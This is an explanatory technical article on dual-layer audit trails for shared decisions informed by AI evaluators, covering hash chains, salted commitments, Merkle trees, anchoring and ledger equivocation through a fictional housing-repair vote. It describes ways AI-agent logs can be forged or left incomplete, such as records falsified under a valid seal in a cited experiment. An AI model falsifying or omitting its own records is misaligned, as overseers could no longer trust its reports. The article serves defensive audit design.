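# Dual-layer audit trails for automated decisions, and the W3C PROV provenance model

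## Why a shared decision needs two kinds of record

An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which someone can later reconstruct and check a decision. When several organisations decide something together, each relying on an AI system to form its view, outsiders need to see who voted, under which rule, and how the parties settled their conflicts. But the organisations need to keep the material behind their votes confidential, because much of it concerns private individuals or commercial terms. In a dual-layer audit trail, each organisation therefore keeps a private local log of its own evaluation, and all of them write votes, rules and outcomes to a shared ledger they can all read. Short cryptographic values on the ledger tie the private logs to it, so an organisation that later substitutes a different log risks being caught.

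A dual-layer audit trail is a design pattern that engineers assemble from older techniques for secure logging. It has no single inventor or specification. For the decision itself, engineers can use PROV, a standard model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. PROV offers a common vocabulary for provenance, a record of the things, activities and people that produced something.

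### Proposal 17

In a fictional example, a town uses an automated system to rank repairs to its public housing. The system scores each request and sends out contractors in order of score. The score now depends on how dangerous the fault is and how long the tenant has waited, with extra points for disabled tenants. Proposal 17 would add the likely cost of delay, so a small leak that will ruin a ceiling by spring would move up the list. It would also merge the separate disability points into the general danger score.

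Each of the five voting participants runs its own AI evaluator, which reads the proposal along with data the participant holds and returns scores and reasons. The housing office reruns last year's repair requests under the new formula. The finance office uses contractors' confidential prices, the tenants' union uses complaints its members sent in confidence, and the disability council uses medical statements. An independent reviewer tests the formula for errors with a method it licenses from a private firm. Each participant treats its evaluator's output as advice and remains responsible for the vote it casts.

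The proposal has a 3–2 majority, with the housing office, the finance office and the reviewer in favour and the tenants' union and the disability council against. But the disability council also files a rights objection, which a majority cannot override under the town's rules. Its evaluator found that wheelchair users with a broken lift would wait longer than before, because a lift fault scores low on danger. The objection suspends the result and sends the matter to the arbiter, a named person authorised by the rules to settle conflicts that a vote leaves open. She approves an amended text that keeps the cost of delay in the formula but sets a minimum rank for any fault that stops a disabled tenant from entering, leaving or using the home. Someone who later saw only "3–2 in favour" would wrongly think the original text had been adopted.

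De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), two researchers at the Spanish bank Grupo Santander, tried something similar on a small scale. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, they had six AI modules judge six technical proposals under four decision rules. They argue that averaging the scores lets enough support cancel any objection, while giving every module a veto tends to end in deadlock. Their compromise rule kept objections that votes could not cancel. It accepted two of the six proposals, and three after one controlled revision of the rule. Each rule ran only once, so the counts mean little. The revision is more relevant here, because a later reader who had a record of the votes but not the version of the rule could not explain why the same votes produced a different outcome.

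### One public log, or five private ones

If the five participants put everything into one public log, anyone could read the medical statements, complaints and contractors' prices. Limiting access to the five would still let the finance office read medical statements, which it has no business reading, and let the housing office read the complaints that some tenants made about it to the union. A participant that expects such exposure has good reason to write down less.

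The opposite arrangement is five private logs and an announcement of only the result. A log is a file to which a program adds a line when something happens. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), these lines are meant to help developers trace faults; the program's code determines what is recorded, and nothing guarantees that the file is complete or unaltered. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, a discussion draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists the problems with using such a file as evidence. Its owner can alter, delete, insert or reorder entries, and an outsider cannot check any of this without trusting the owner.

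*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi et al., 2025) reports a survey of 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Twenty-three said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one described people making mass changes to fit their performance targets, then changing everything back after the audit. These are self-reports from an online panel, so they do not establish how common the practice is, but they give the worry about private logs some basis in reported experience.

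The weaker parties have the most to lose from this arrangement. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, observes that public bodies typically keep informal records of what communities contribute to their AI systems, with only weak links to later changes in those systems. With five private logs, the disability council would have to rely on the housing office to tell it what happened to the council's objection.

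A shared decision therefore needs a second record, a ledger. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) uses that word for a log that writers can only add to and from which nobody ever removes data. In practice, whoever runs the computer can usually change the file, so designers aim to make the ledger tamper-evident, meaning that readers can detect a later change even though nothing prevents it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) includes tamper evidence in its definition of an audit trail, along with time order and enough context to make sense of each entry.

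### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in the finance office's log would give a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find other data with a matching hash. When the finance office votes, it can publish the hash of its log on the shared ledger, a step that engineers call anchoring. The hash does not display the log's contents. If the office gives the log to an auditor two years later, the auditor can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to check that the log has not changed. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, applies the same idea to single fields. Its log keeps a hash-based stand-in for a sensitive value, and the owner can disclose the value later.

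A digital signature shows who signed a document. The signer uses a secret key, which is a long number, to calculate a value from the document. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the value was calculated from this exact document with that secret key. Unlike a handwritten signature, it can't be cut out and pasted under another text.

### Integrity, authenticity, completeness, truth

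These tools establish less than they seem to. For example, one line in the finance office's log records that version 4 of its evaluator gave Proposal 17 a score of 81 out of 100 on 3 March.

Integrity means that the line has not changed since the office anchored it, and the published hash can confirm this. Authenticity means that the line comes from the finance office and not from someone using its name. A signature can confirm this if the office kept its key secret and readers have good reason to believe that the key is the office's. Completeness means that nothing is missing. A log would be incomplete if, for example, the office ran its evaluator five times, got four scores below 50 and logged only the fifth. Truth means that the line matches what happened. Neither the hash nor the signature can confirm this, because an office can sign and hash a score that its evaluator never gave.

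Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this last gap in *Hearsay*. They took aider, a program that drives a language model through coding tasks, added a hash-based seal over its records, and made the program write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The seal verified in all 28 runs. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about written records of decisions. Mechanical checks can show whether a record has the right form, but "a false record passes every check", and finding the falsehood takes something outside the record.

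A rule that uses only the finance office's log cannot establish whether that log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof of this for the actions of AI agents, and it carries over easily. Suppose that in one history the finance office ran its evaluator once and logged the run, and in another it ran it five times and logged only one. The log is identical in both, so the rule must return the same verdict. A verdict of "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and hashes don't help, since they cover only the entries that exist. A second record that the finance office does not write would help, such as a list of runs kept by the company that hosts the model.

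Some claims about completeness go further than this allows. Kamimura aims at trails that are "provably complete", and *Mandato* has an auditor verify completeness without trusting the operator. Both rely on structures that expose the later removal of an entry, but these cannot reveal an evaluation that was never logged. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) are more careful in *Agent Flight Recorder*, and explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their system for logging AI agents. Even when a log is complete, the auditor may receive only part of it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that every record in an exported batch may verify even though other records are missing. Its developers admit that their own software once gave a reassuring answer about whether a batch was complete when it had no way to determine this.

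For Proposal 17, the difficulty is greater for evaluations than for votes and objections. The town can rule that a vote or an objection counts only once it is on the shared ledger, so nobody gains by hiding one. But evaluations happen inside the participants' own systems, and the ledger holds only what each participant chose to send about them.

### Who could cheat, and how

A participant can rewrite its own log. If wheelchair users later complain, the housing office may edit its log to make it look as if its evaluator had flagged the problem. Anchoring the log's hash at the time of the vote exposes such an edit, because the edited log no longer matches the hash, but it does not expose an entry that was false from the start.

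The ledger's operator can show different versions to different readers, which cryptographers call equivocation. The disability council might see a ledger with its objection filed before the deadline, while the arbiter sees one where the objection arrived too late. Each version can be internally consistent. When Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a second, conflicting history at ten different points in a log of 10,000 entries, checks on the log alone caught none of them. Comparing the log with values they had published on a blockchain, outside the operator's control, caught all ten. Signatures from both sides of an exchange also limit the operator, since it cannot forge what others have signed. But *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which uses such double signatures on a central ledger, still has to assume that the operator will not omit or reorder records.

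A bare hash protects a long, unpredictable document well, but an outsider can uncover a short, predictable value by hashing every candidate and seeing which one matches. Suppose the finance office publishes the hash of its score alone, and everybody knows that scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100. A laptop can test all 101 candidates in an instant. Cryptographic commitments prevent this by mixing in a secret random number before hashing.

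Several parties can also collude. If the housing office runs the ledger, and the finance office and the reviewer cooperate, the three can produce new logs, a new ledger and new hashes that all agree. A copy that the tenants' union or the disability council saved on the day of the vote would expose them. Counting signatures does not protect against collusion, because one actor can hold several keys. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), an experimental protocol for recording AI decisions, therefore leaves it to whoever checks the record to decide whether an outside witness to a log is independent of the party that wrote the log.

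### Which fields go where

A field goes on the shared ledger if the other participants need it to check that the decision followed the rules. Otherwise it stays in the local log, and the other participants see only a value that can later be used to check that the field hasn't been changed.

| Part of Proposal 17 | Local log (private) | Shared ledger (all participants) | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
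| Proposal text | The copy that the evaluator read | Full text and version number | Hash of the text |
| Evidence | Repair histories, prices, complaints, medical statements | None | Commitment to the evidence file |
| Evaluator | Model version, settings, instructions | Name of the responsible participant | Commitment to the log entry |
| Scores and reasons | All scores, full reasoning | A short public reason, if the rules require one | Commitment to the log entry |
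| Vote | Who inside the organisation authorised it | Vote, time, participant's signature | Log entry number |
| Voting rule | The version that the participant applied | Full rule and version in force | Version number and hash |
| Rights objection | Case files and test results | Ground, rule invoked, time, status | Commitment to the case files |
| Arbiter's ruling | Each participant's confidential submission | Arbiter's name and authority, reasons, amended text | Hashes of the submissions and the amended text |

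Whether to publish the scores is the most debatable choice in the table. Published scores would let tenants compare the five evaluators, but a detailed finance score might let a contractor work out what its competitors charge. The scores are therefore private in the table, although a short reason can be made public.

Existing systems split their records in a similar way. In *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, a ledger entry holds the hash of a proposal, the versions of the policies in force and a pointer to a decision record stored elsewhere. Agent Flight Recorder separates the full content of each action, which it can encrypt, from a small record that carries the content's hash. It attributes the "two-layer pattern" of a local chain of hashes with periodic publication elsewhere to earlier work on blockchain-assisted logging, and traces the chains to a 1999 paper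 by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey on secure audit logs. Kamimura's draft also arranges existing protocols and defines no new one. Agent Flight Recorder's event format has fields for human approval and for delegation between agents but none for a ballot or a rights objection, so a town using it to record Proposal 17 would have to design those parts itself.

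## How a private log is tied to the shared ledger

### Chaining the entries

If the finance office anchors a single hash of its whole log file, an auditor can check the log only by getting all of it, and a mismatch does not show which entry has changed. Logging systems usually build a hash chain instead. Each time the office adds an entry, its software hashes the new entry together with the previous hash:

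```
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)
```

Here rᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function (typically SHA-256, which gives 32 bytes), and ‖ means that one string of bytes follows another. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. With four entries, the finance office's log looks like this:

```
h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ r₁)    r₁: evaluator version 4 starts
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂)    r₂: Proposal 17 scores 81
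h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)    r₃: the director approves a yes vote
h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ r₄)    r₄: the office sends the vote
```

Suppose someone changes the score in r₂ to 91. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the start finds that h₁ matches the stored value but h₂ doesn't. Each value is used to calculate the next, so every later value also differs from the stored one, and the first mismatch shows where the edit begins.

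This works only if the forger leaves the stored values alone, and the finance office has no reason to do that. The formula contains no secret, so the office can change the score to 91, recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄, and overwrite the old values. The log is then internally consistent, and checking it alone will not reveal the edit. A copy of the old h₄, kept where the office cannot alter it, will reveal the edit. One value is enough because h₄ depends on all four entries.

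Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain on its own by editing or deleting single entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain exposed the change at nine of the positions but missed it at the very last entry, which has no entry after it to check against. A forger who also recomputed the later values would have passed the check at every position.

### Turning a record into bytes

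A hash function works on bytes, and software can turn the same record into bytes in many ways. One program writes the score before the vote, another writes the vote first, and a third writes 81 as 81.0. Each version produces a different hash. A finance office that replaced its database between the vote and the audit could therefore fail the check even if it had not tampered with any records.

The participants therefore have to agree on a fixed serialisation, one exact rule for turning a record into bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder uses a deterministic form of CBOR, a compact binary format, with set rules for ordering fields and encoding numbers. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026), which records what coding agents had permission to do, uses the more familiar text format JSON but sorts the field names.

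The opposite mistake is more dangerous because it can give two different records the same hash, even though nobody has broken the hash function. If the software joins the fields with nothing between them, a score of 8 in ward 17 and a score of 81 in ward 7 both become "817". *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) avoids this by encoding the length of each field and fixing the field order. Its prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI, logs decisions about whether an AI request may go ahead.

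Zhou found such a mix-up in the part of the CATP software that translates requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into a common form. This translator joins the parts of a command with spaces, so a command to delete one file called "old plans" and a command to delete two files called "old" and "plans" would have the same translation and the same hash. Zhou did not show that anyone could exploit this in a running system, but no later step can repair it, because every later hash and signature covers the translated version.

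*KYA* (Quadri, 2026), an open-source governance package for AI agents, fixes a related weakness by marking the type of each value before hashing. A common Python shortcut converts any unfamiliar value to plain text, which makes a date indistinguishable from text that spells the same date.

### Hiding entries that someone could guess

An ordinary hash does not hide a short entry, such as the finance office's score out of 100. If the finance office publishes the hash of a line that holds only a rating from 1 to 5 and a yes or no vote, the housing office can learn both in at most ten guesses. A stronger hash function would not help, because the housing office simply hashes each guess and compares the result with the published hash. Beshane warns that hashing does not keep fields with few possible values confidential.

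Engineers call the secret random number in a commitment a salt. The office generates a long one for each entry and keeps it in its local log:

```
cᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ rᵢ)
```

The finance office publishes the commitment cᵢ and keeps the salt sᵢ and the entry rᵢ private. The housing office still has only ten lines to try, but it must try each with every possible salt. Even a 16-byte salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need around ten billion billion years for a single line. To open the commitment later, the finance office gives an auditor the salt and the entry, and the auditor repeats the hash and compares the result with cᵢ. The office cannot claim a different vote, because it would need another salt and entry with the same hash, which in practice nobody can find.

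Careless handling of salts can easily undo this protection. If the office uses one salt for the whole log, an auditor who opens a single entry learns the salt and can guess all the other entries. A shared salt also gives equal entries equal commitments, so readers could see that the office gave two proposals the same rating without knowing the rating itself. Salts should have a fixed length, or a dishonest owner could claim that the last few bytes of the salt were the start of the entry. If the office loses a salt, it can no longer prove what it committed to.

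An encrypted log still needs salts. Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt an event's content, but the hash in its separate record comes from the unencrypted content. Anyone who sees the record can test guesses against that hash, so content with few possible values needs a random value, or salt, added to it before hashing. Data-protection law may still treat a salted hash as personal data.

The office can build its chain from the commitments, as hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ). An auditor can then check that the chain is intact without reading any entries.

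### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A chain is inefficient when the auditor needs only one entry. Suppose the finance office has published the latest value of a chain with a million entries, and the auditor asks to see the first. To connect that entry to the published value, the office has to hand over all 999,999 later commitments, about 32 megabytes of data. The commitments don't reveal the later entries, but the auditor has to fetch and hash every one.

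A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each commitment to get a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. That value is the root. An eight-entry tree looks like this:

```
                       ROOT
                 /              \
            N1234                N5678
           /     \              /     \
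        N12       N34        N56       N78
       /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
      L1   L2   L3   L4    L5   L6   L7   L8
```

In the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, changing one record changes its hash and the hash at each level above it, up to the root. Publishing the root therefore makes any later change to a record detectable.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the tree, the office discloses the entry and its salt along with three hashes: L4, N12 and N5678. The auditor does the rest:

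1. Compute L3 from the entry and its salt.
2. Hash L3 with L4 to get N34.
3. Hash N12 with N34 to get N1234.
4. Hash N1234 with N5678 and compare the result with the published root.

These three hashes and the entry's position form the inclusion proof. Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million entries fit into 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each. That is 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the chain.

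The proof for entry 3 includes L4, the hash of neighbouring entry 4. If the office salted entry 3 but not entry 4, the auditor could guess the contents of entry 4 and check each guess against L4. Every entry in a tree therefore needs its own salt, even if the office never expects to disclose it.

The tree has caused trouble in practice because, without precautions, nothing distinguishes a leaf from a value higher up. N12 is the hash of L1 followed by L2, so a cheat could present those 64 bytes as a log entry and support them with a valid, slightly shorter proof. Designers prevent this with domain separation, which means putting a different fixed label in front of the data for each purpose before hashing. Beshane uses one label for leaves and another for the values above them. Zhou also labels policies, actions and log entries differently, so that nobody can pass off the hash of a policy as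 the hash of an action.

When a tree has an odd number of entries, a common fix is to count the last one twice to complete the pair, but then a log with entries A, B and C has the same root as a log with A, B, C and C. If C is a tenant's complaint, the tenants' union could claim to have logged it twice. Beshane's solution is to sign the true number of entries along with the root and check every proof against that number.

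Crosby and Wallach, two computer scientists at Rice University, brought Merkle trees into the design of tamper-evident logs in 2009. They considered the existing cryptographic methods too slow. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* proposes a "history tree" in which the work for each operation grows only logarithmically with the size of the log. Their implementation handled more than 1,750 new events per second and more than 8,000 audits per second, far more than a town council would need.

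### Anchoring, and how often

Suppose the finance office anchors its log every hour. At 10:00 its software builds a Merkle tree over the entries since 9:00 and publishes the root on the shared ledger, along with the office's name, a batch number, the number of entries, the time and a signature. It also needs a link to the previous anchor, so that nobody can drop a whole batch unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues build the link into the published value:

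```
Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)
```

Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, and Rₜ, the value recorded on the ledger, is the hash of Mₜ with Rₜ₋₁. If the office later deletes batch t − 1 from its log, it can no longer show how Rₜ was derived. An inclusion proof has one extra step, in which the auditor computes Rₜ from Mₜ and Rₜ₋₁. For a batch of 100 entries, the whole proof contains eight hashes, or 256 bytes.

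The office can change any entry that has not yet been anchored. If it anchors hourly, entries stay open to change for up to an hour. An entry made at 9:01, for example, can be altered until the 10:00 anchor, and the altered version will match the ledger from then on. If publication fails at 10:00, the entry can still be changed until a later attempt succeeds. A log's owner can also delay publication on purpose, so someone has to check that anchors arrive on time.

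Zhou demonstrated the limit with a log of 600 entries and an independently kept checkpoint that covered the first 400. The checkpoint was enough to detect the loss when he cut the log back to 350 entries, but not when he cut it back to 550, because the entries missing then were all newer than the checkpoint.

An hour between anchors is long enough for someone to tamper with the record on Proposal 17. If the disability council files its objection at 9:30, the finance office could add a warning about wheelchair users to its own 9:10 entry and appear to have noticed the problem first. The town can prevent this by counting a vote only if the log entry it cites is already covered by an anchor. Hourly anchors are then good enough for routine entries. A shorter interval requires more anchors but leaves fewer entries open to rewriting. Schneier and Kelsey, whose work on secure logs is discussed below,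 tie the choice to how often the designer expects a break-in. A designer who expects one every minute should send entries away at least that often.

The ledger entry and the log entry must also agree in content, which a signature does not guarantee. Zhou created receipts with valid signatures that contradicted the log entries they cited, for example on the decision recorded. His verifier accepted such receipts because it lacked five necessary comparisons, and rejected them once he added those comparisons. An auditor of Proposal 17 should compare the vote on the ledger with the vote in the log, field by field, even when every hash and signature is valid.

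### Dating a record from both sides

Anchoring descends from a method for proving the date of a digital document. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, start from the laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, so an inventor can't slip in an earlier page without leaving traces. A digital file has no such pages. Their substitute is a time-stamping service to which a customer sends only the hash of a document. The service answers the n-th request with a signed certificate:

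```
Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)
Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))
```

The certificate contains the sequence number, the time tₙ, the customer's number IDₙ, the document's hash yₙ and a link Lₙ to the previous request. The service also tells each customer who made the next request. A challenger who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, check that it contains the disputed hash, and then go on to the customer after that.

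The links constrain even a dishonest service. It cannot backdate a document, because the document's hash would have to appear in certificates that other customers already hold, and it cannot postdate one, because the certificate would have to include requests that have not yet come in. Haber and Stornetta acknowledge that the service could still invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

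Publishing a chain's current hash where nobody can quietly change it makes an invented chain much harder to pass off as real. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used this scheme since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show its hash at the time in the New York Times, so a forger would have to replace the printed newspapers as well as the chain. This original form of anchoring long predates Bitcoin, whose founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta's work. The published value also has to remain available. *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, a later abstract by Haber and Stornetta, names only two requirements for the scheme's security, one-way hash functions and reliable access to certain hash values.

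Haber and Stornetta also explain that a time stamp proves a document existed by a certain time, not when it was written. If the finance office anchors an entry at 10:00, it may have written the entry at 9:59 or a month before. To prove that an entry is no older than a certain time, the office can copy the newest hash from the shared ledger into the entry when it writes it. The office could not have known that hash before it appeared, so the entry cannot be older than the hash. With both limits, an auditor could confirm, for instance, that the finance office logged its evaluation after the final text of Proposal 17 went on the ledger and before the vote. This assumes that every reader sees the same anchors, which depends on who runs the ledger.

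### Keys that the logging machine erases

A burglar who takes over the finance office's logging machine at 9:40 has twenty minutes to rewrite entries before the next anchor. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a log from 1998 that limits what such an intruder can do to earlier entries. The machine holds a secret key and uses it to calculate a message authentication code (MAC), a check value that only someone with the key can produce. After each entry it replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

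```
Yⱼ   = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Eⱼ ‖ Wⱼ)
Zⱼ   = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)
Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ)
```

Eⱼ is the j-th entry in encrypted form, Wⱼ is its type, Yⱼ is the chain value and Aⱼ is the current key. An intruder finds only the key for the next entry. To forge an older entry, he would need an older key, which he could get only by reversing the hash function. A trusted machine elsewhere received the first key, A₀, when the log began, so it can calculate every later key and check every Zⱼ.

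Engineers call a log with this property forward-secure. The intruder can still delete entries, though the trusted machine will detect this when it next compares records with the compromised one. He can also write anything he likes from 9:40 onwards. If he breaks in before the machine has erased the key it just used, the latest entry is exposed as well. Quadri credits the first such logs to Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee in 1997, a year before Schneier and Kelsey's paper.

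Forward security protects a log against intruders, but much less against its owner. The scheme assumes that the machine erases its old keys. A finance office that secretly keeps a copy of A₀ can derive every key and rebuild the whole log. The first version of Quadri's package uses one fixed key and does not erase it, so whoever holds that key can both check the log and forge it. He acknowledges that the key holder has to be trustworthy. In a decision with five participants who do not fully trust each other, anchors matter more than secret keys, because anyone can check an anchor without gaining the ability to forge the log.

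Schneier and Kelsey also describe a way of linking logs directly to each other, which they call a hash lattice. Two machines exchange their current chain values from time to time, and each records the other's value in its own log with the time. The receiving machine first checks that the sender's clock is approximately right and records an error if it isn't. If the five participants did this every day, the finance office could not rewrite last week's entries without also changing entries in the other four logs. The exchange would be a sensible backup when the shared ledger is unreachable.

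### Two writers at once, and power cuts

A log's chain can split in two by accident. Suppose two programs at the housing office finish at the same moment. Both read h₉₉ as the latest chain value, and both write an entry 100 that builds on it. An auditor cannot tell the resulting split from an attempt at fraud.

The remedy is to let only one program append at a time. Quadri uses the database's locking functions and gives each task its own chain so that unrelated tasks do not wait for each other. Zhou keeps one chain per agent per day. When he started 20 writers in parallel, they produced a single valid chain with all 20 entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that a log without such a lock lost 9.66% of records with two simultaneous writers and 31.32% with eight. Adding a lock and forcing each write to disk eliminated the losses but increased the delay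 per write to about 4.5 times its previous length. Hash checks do not reveal records lost before they enter the chain.

Forcing writes to disk matters because a computer usually reports a write as finished while the data are still in memory. If the power then fails, the entry is lost, even though the evaluator has already returned its score and the office may have acted on it. Beshane argues that no software can avoid this problem without making the system wait, because a system that answers before the record is on disk cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

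RuntimeGuard-AI makes the choice visible. For every decision it returns a signed receipt with the record's hash, its sequence number and a field that states whether the record is durable. In "buffered" mode the answer comes quickly and the field says no. In the two synchronised modes the software waits until the operating system confirms the write to disk, and only then issues a receipt that says yes. Beshane measured the price on an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel workers:

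| Mode | Median delay per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record, signed | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Synchronised, data only | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Synchronised, data and file details | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Hashing and signing take little time compared with waiting for the disk, which cuts the rate by a factor of more than 110. The rate stayed near 243 per second with one, four or eight workers, and the median delay rose from about 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds, because each worker had to wait its turn to append.

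Sixteen milliseconds don't matter for the vote on Proposal 17, but the time adds up when the housing office reruns a year of repair requests. With 40,000 requests and a durable record for each, logging would take just under three minutes, which still seems acceptable for a record that someone may need in a dispute. These figures come from one machine and one simple rule. "Durable" here means safe on that machine's disk, provided that the disk and the operating system behave as documented, and doesn't imply a second copy. Beshane is unusually explicit about such limits because he built this version after finding that the released prototype did not reproduce the performance he had claimed in an earlier paper.

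His software also stops altogether if a write fails, because continuing would leave a gap in the sequence numbers that nobody could later distinguish from a deletion. After a crash, it discards a half-written final record but will not open a log with damage anywhere else.

Receipts are useful to the other participants too. If the disability council sends its test results to the housing office's evaluator and keeps the signed receipt, it can later demand the matching log entry and an inclusion proof. If the housing office cannot produce them, it has to explain why. The receipt proves that the office's system acknowledged the request, but not that the evaluator considered the results.

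### What the link costs

Excluding disk synchronisation, the cryptography adds little time or storage per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues logged 10,000 simulated agent actions in each of 30 runs, adding one part of their design at a time. Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds and used 272 bytes per event. The full system, with chain, Merkle trees and signed anchors, took 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes, about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain logging. Their abstract incorrectly gives the full system's totals as the amount it "adds".

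The software closes a batch after every 100 events, builds the tree and signs the anchor, so about one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds. The median does not reflect these pauses. On 38 events from real coding sessions, the full system added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. All timings come from a single computer.

Publishing the anchors costs money if the ledger is a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchor transactions on a test network to measure the computation that each one uses, then multiplied by assumed fees. They compared Ethereum's main chain with a cheaper "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on the main chain. Their estimates are for 100,000 events arriving at one per second:

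| Events per anchor | Time open to rewriting | Cost on main chain | Cost on layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Each anchor costs the same however many events it covers. At the assumed fees, a finance office that anchors every hour for a year would publish 8,760 anchors and pay about $20 on layer 2 or $60,000 on the main chain. Fees on these networks fluctuate widely, so the ratio between the two totals is more informative than the amounts.

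The study does not show that the town should pay for a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against cheaper alternatives, such as signed summaries or a commercial time-stamping service. They think a public chain is worthwhile mainly for parties that have not agreed on a neutral intermediary in advance. The five participants in Proposal 17 already share a set of rules and an arbiter, and could agree on an intermediary.

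Any ledger they choose holds only a 32-byte hash and a few identifying details for each batch, and none of the evaluations. If the finance office's disk fails and the office has no second copy of the log, the anchors will still prove that a log existed on 3 March, but nobody will be able to recover its contents.

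## Who runs the shared ledger and how conflicting copies are caught

Anchors protect the five private logs only if every reader sees the same anchors on the shared ledger, and whoever runs the ledger can show different readers different copies. For example, if the housing office runs it and the disability council files its rights objection to Proposal 17, the office's server could give the council and the tenants' union a copy with the objection at entry 5. It could give the arbiter a copy in which entry 5 is a routine anchor from the finance office. The arbiter would then see a 3–2 vote but no objection to rule on.

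A ledger equivocates when it shows conflicting copies to different parties. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) requires ledgers to prevent this. Published as RFC 9943 and usually known as SCITT, it is an internet standard for ledgers of signed statements.

Each of the two copies would pass the checks described so far, so to catch the operator, someone needs evidence from both.

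### Signed states and consistency proofs

That evidence is a signed ledger state. After adding entries, the operator signs a statement giving the number of entries, the Merkle root and the time. Certificate Transparency (version 2 is RFC 9162), a system of public logs for the certificates that authenticate websites, calls this statement a signed tree head. Readers save the latest signed statement they have seen.

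On the next visit a reader asks for a consistency proof, the hashes that show that the new state extends the saved one. Suppose the council saved a state with six entries and the ledger now has eight, arranged like the eight-entry tree shown earlier:

```
old root (6 entries) = H(N1234 ‖ N56)
new root (8 entries) = H(N1234 ‖ H(N56 ‖ N78))
```

The operator sends N1234, N56 and N78. The council recomputes the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged, because the same N1234 and N56 went into both roots. If the operator had removed the objection from entry 5 in the meantime, N56 would have changed and no set of hashes would produce both roots. For a ledger with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes.

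The arbiter can run the same check without detecting the fork, because her copy has its own consistent history. The fork becomes visible when she and the council compare states. If both states have eight entries but different roots, the operator's two signatures prove the equivocation to any outsider. If one state has eight entries and the other has eleven, the arbiter and the council ask the operator for a consistency proof linking the two states, which it cannot supply. The operator may claim that its server is down, and an unanswered request is weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures.

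If readers never compare their copies, the fork can last indefinitely, although the operator has to keep the two groups apart from then on. *AUDITA* (2026), a design for auditing AI agents, credits "fork consistency" to SUNDR, a file system for untrusted servers. Under fork consistency, once a server has hidden one user's change from another, it can never show either of them the other's later changes without being detected. The housing office would therefore have to hide the arbiter's decision from the council too. The council would probably hear of it another way, but perhaps only after the town had started ranking repairs by the new formula.

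The town can make comparison automatic by requiring every vote, objection and ruling to include the signed ledger state that its author last saw. The council would then find that the root in the arbiter's signed decision does not match the council's copy.

### Witnesses

A witness compares ledger states for readers who don't keep earlier ones. It stores the last state it countersigned and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two, so an honest witness never signs both branches of a fork. The check needs only hashes, so the witness does not have to read any entries.

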